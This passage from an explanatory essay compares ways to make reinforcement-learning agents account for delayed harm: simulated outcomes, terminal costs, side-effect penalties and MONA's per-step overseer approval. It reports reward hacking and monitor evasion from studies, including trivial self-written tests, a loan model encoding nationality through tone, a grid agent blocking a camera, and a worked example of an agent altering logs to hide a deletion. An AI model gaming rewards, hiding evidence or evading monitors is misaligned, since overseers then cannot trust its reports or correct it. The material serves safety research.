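| DPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility both rose, although satisfaction ended much lower than under immediate feedback. Immediate satisfaction and utility also conflicted in the other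 two tasks, and simulated outcomes again improved utility.

Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person used one of the two chatbots in one of ten shopping scenarios, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted each return as regret.

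| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that tested both chatbots on real users and looked only at ratings from the end of the conversation would have found them about equally good.

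The training also affected performance on other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test for made-up claims, the original model's accuracy was 0.57. Accuracy was 0.50 after training on immediate feedback on shopping advice and 0.58 after training on simulated outcomes.

In principle, a long enough simulation comes as close as one likes to counting everything. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers N steps and rewards differ by at most Δ, the rest of the future can change the comparison between two runs by at most

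γ^(N+1) · Δ / (1 − γ)

This is almost the same bound as for an extended episode, but simulated steps cost no calendar time.

The bound covers harm that comes after the simulation ends, but not harm that the simulation leaves out. If a failed restore carries a penalty of 200 and deleting the backup earns a reward of 1, the agent learns to keep the backup only if at least one simulated future in 200 contains a failed restore. If the world model never produces one, the damage has a weight of 0, as it would without a simulation.

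The harm in the experiments was easy to simulate because it was a missing feature that could be looked up in a table. The researchers acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for processes with many stages. It may also be harder to keep a terminal agent from influencing the simulation. The world model needs a record of what the agent did to the machine, but if its input also includes the agent's note that the backup was redundant, the agent can improve its score by writing such notes.

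### Charging for the state left behind

Damage that appears late has often left a trace by the time the episode ends. The bearing is already worn, or the backup is already missing. A designer can charge for this with a terminal cost K(S_T), which the reward function subtracts on the last step. For a shortcut that pays b on step k, the charge has a weight of γ^(T−k), so the shortcut wins when

γ^(T−k) · K < b

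If the penalty c would arrive on step k + D, after the cutoff at step T, the right charge at the cutoff is the penalty's discounted value there, K = γ^(k+D−T) · c. Seen from step k, that charge is discounted by a further γ^(T−k), so the penalty's total weight is γ^D, the same as if the episode had continued.

Suppose a controller in a 30-day episode with γ = 0.99 can gain 1 by skipping a service on day 25, but the pump will then fail on day 65, with a penalty of 5. The failure comes 35 days after the episode ends, so the terminal penalty on day 30 is 0.99³⁵ × 5, or about 3.5. Discounted back to day 25, the penalty is about 3.3, which is more than the gain of 1, so the controller services the pump.

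Partial-episode bootstrapping adds a value at the same place, but it uses the learner's own estimate. Here the designer supplies the value, so no training episode has to reach the failure, and the method also works for REINFORCE and GRPO. The designer does have to measure the wear on day 30 and estimate the later loss, though a rough estimate is often enough. In the Last Moment problem, for example, an agent that jumps on the last step gains 1 and ends in state B. Any penalty above 1 for ending there makes it stay in A, even if the true loss from 100 more steps in B would have been 100.

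A terminal cost can also avoid GRPO's weakness with rare disasters, because it subtracts the expected damage from the reward in every run. Suppose the verifier subtracts 4 from the reward of each attempt in the earlier group of 16 that ends without the backup. The average advantage of deletion changes from +0.5 to −0.97, so training now discourages deletion.

However, someone has to include the backup in the checks, and the check has to test whether the backup is still usable. If the verifier only looks for a file with the right name, an agent can replace the backup with an empty file and still pass.

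### Paying the agent to keep options open

One way to avoid such a list is to reward the agent for leaving many things possible. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues add a reward for the agent's ability to complete tasks that someone might set it later. Each future task i is to reach a particular state of the world, and Vᵢ*(s) is the value of the best policy for that task from state s. *Be Considerate* (2021) writes out the simplest version of the added reward:

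β(1 − γ) Σ F(i) Vᵢ*(s) while the episode continues

β Σ F(i) Vᵢ*(s) when it ends

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, and β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. Krakovna and colleagues give every possible state the same probability. The factor 1 − γ makes the total added reward the same whether the episode ends in a state or stays there forever, because a reward of β(1 − γ)V on every step adds up to βV after discounting. With γ = 1, the factor is 0 and the agent receives the whole added reward when the episode ends.

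Suppose half of all possible states include the backup, and every state is reachable while it exists. With γ = 1, deleting the backup lowers the terminal reward from β to β/2, so an agent that gains 1 by deleting it will keep it if β is above 2, even if nobody specified that backups matter.

The reward doesn't reflect how much people need a file, though. Deleting a temporary file also rules out half of the states, and each further deletion rules out half of the states that remain. If an agent has already deleted five temporary files that cannot be restored, deleting the backup lowers its reward by only β/64.

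This version can also miss damage that a perfect successor would prevent. Vᵢ* measures value under the best possible policy from the cutoff on, and that policy would service the worn pump in time. The worn bearing therefore barely lowers the agent's reward, even if nobody actually services the pump and it fails.

Attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues, compares each action with doing nothing. It takes a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalizes the agent for changing its ability to earn them:

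penalty = λ · average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|

Each Qᵢ is an ordinary discounted action value. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, and a failure D steps from now will lower it by c whatever the agent does next. The penalty today is λγ^D · c, and the agent takes the shortcut if this is less than b. Increasing λ tenfold therefore extends the longest delay at which the penalty deters the agent by only as much as making the failure ten times as severe would. If the agent has to learn Qᵢ from short episodes, Qᵢ may omit failures that occur after those episodes end.

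Penalties for side effects also reduce performance. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports tests in a grid world of living cell patterns, where agents are meant to complete tasks without disturbing unrelated patterns. When the task was to remove patterns, the penalty size λ made little difference up to about 0.35. Above that, the agents soon stopped doing the task, and the side effects disappeared only then. When the task was to create patterns, every trained agent scored worse than an agent that did nothing. In a navigation task, the agents didn't learn to walk through the robust patterns instead of the fragile ones with any penalty.

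In the creation task, the experimenters kept γ at 0.97 so that the agents would discount later losses. Exploring agents usually destroyed their new patterns by accident some steps after creating them. With a higher γ, that loss would have canceled the reward, and the agents would not have learned to create any patterns.

### An overseer's approval at each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the future out of the agent's objective and leave it to an overseer. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent picks each action to maximize

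r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No later reward affects the update for that action, so γ is effectively 0. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of the individual steps.

Suppose deleting a backup would gain a terminal agent 1, but the overseer expects the deletion to cause a loss of 4. Under MONA, the approval is −4, so the agent keeps the backup. A loss the overseer expects in ten years can count as much as one expected tomorrow. But a loss the overseer overlooks counts for nothing, even if it occurs during the episode. If a deletion breaks the build 50 commands later, ordinary reinforcement learning would penalize the deletion, but MONA would not unless the overseer had foreseen the break.

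MONA was instead designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, who helped develop it, gives the example of an agent that tampers with its own reward signal to make high rewards easier to get later. Under MONA, the tampering step gets no credit for those later rewards, so training doesn't encourage it. He adds that an agent can still seek approval by bad means within a single step.

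Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, using the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps, writing test cases and then writing code that earned reward for passing them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

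In the second experiment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The conventionally trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. For one applicant, it described the same finances more negatively when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". With MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

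The third was a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect 2. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, there were horizons at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

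That experiment used a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, in which the agent optimizes over M steps and the overseer's approval covers what comes after. M-step training resembles a fixed time limit with a terminal reward, except that the limit moves forward with the agent and an overseer's judgment, rather than a formula, sets the terminal reward. Farquhar and colleagues prefer it to a low γ because it keeps a high weight on nearby rewards and gives rewards beyond the horizon no direct influence.

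These experiments provide good evidence that a short horizon can remove the incentive to set up a later reward hack. They don't test whether an overseer can anticipate slow damage. The two language-model environments last only two steps, and in the grid the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved well. The researchers expect agents trained with MONA to perform less well, because they won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. They advise against using MONA for current systems and would rather increase monitoring.

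### What an agent gains from a later score

An agent that values reward in later runs already has a reason to hide damage. If developers revise scores later, an agent that values only its current score also has a reason to hide damage.

Suppose deletion gains 1 and the expected penalty is 4 if developers can trace a failed restore to the agent. The agent can also alter a log, which costs it 0.5 in reward and lowers the chance that they trace the failure from certainty to 10 percent. Its expected scores are:

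| | Delete openly | Delete and alter the log | Keep the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score fixed when the run ends | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score revised after a failed restore | −3 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a fixed score, the agent deletes the backup file and has no reason to hide the deletion, but with a revisable score, it also hides the evidence. To make keeping the backup the best choice, developers need at least a 12.5 percent chance of tracing the failure even after the agent has altered the log. The longer a score can be revised, the more opportunities an agent has to reduce that chance.

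The discussion under Cotra's post includes an extreme version. If developers can edit a reward at any later time, a model might accept low rewards for a while to gain control of the computers and raise its own scores. One participant objects that this assumes the model values reward itself, and that a model that has learned to care about not harming people would gain nothing by editing its reward. The reply is that each late correction still favors models that care about long-run reward or about something that depends on it. The objector accepts that corrections would make the model care about the longer term, but not that its long-term aims would have to be dangerous.

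Cohen and colleagues' boxed myopic agent has a short horizon to remove the incentive to influence the outside world. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It seeks only the reward from the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. It can't affect the outside world until then, and afterwards nothing outside can affect its reward. But the box doesn't prevent unintended harm from a plan that merely looked good. If the operator approves a maintenance plan and leaves, the reward won't reflect a pump failure that the plan causes 40 days later.

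MONA and RLHS disagree about how to handle this trade-off. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging plans in advance, combined with other methods to catch single bad actions, will be safer for future superhuman systems than showing evaluators the outcomes. They support this with another loan experiment. They gave the agent's summary to a frozen model, let that model decide, and used the result as the approval instead of judging the summary itself. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, even though it still optimized only one step at a time.

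By contrast, Liang and colleagues worry that an agent can manipulate an evaluator's predictions, as their chatbots did when trained on immediate feedback. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its overseer expect good results.

The two sets of results are compatible because the measured outcomes differ. In the shopping task, the outcome was whether the customer got the required feature, which is what the designers wanted. In the loan task, the researchers deliberately chose an outcome that rewarded something they had forbidden. Later outcomes are therefore more useful when the measure is hard to satisfy in the wrong way and the agent can't alter the record. A failed restore is fairly hard to satisfy in the wrong way, because hardly anyone would want one, but whether the agent can alter the record depends on who controls the logs.

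Developers can also use later outcomes to train the overseer without changing the score of the run that caused them. If backups turn out to be missing, the overseer can learn to object to deletions in new runs. This is slower, and the first failures go unpunished. But an agent that values only its current score gains nothing by hiding a deletion the overseer has already judged. An agent that also values reward in later runs would still have a reason to hide it.
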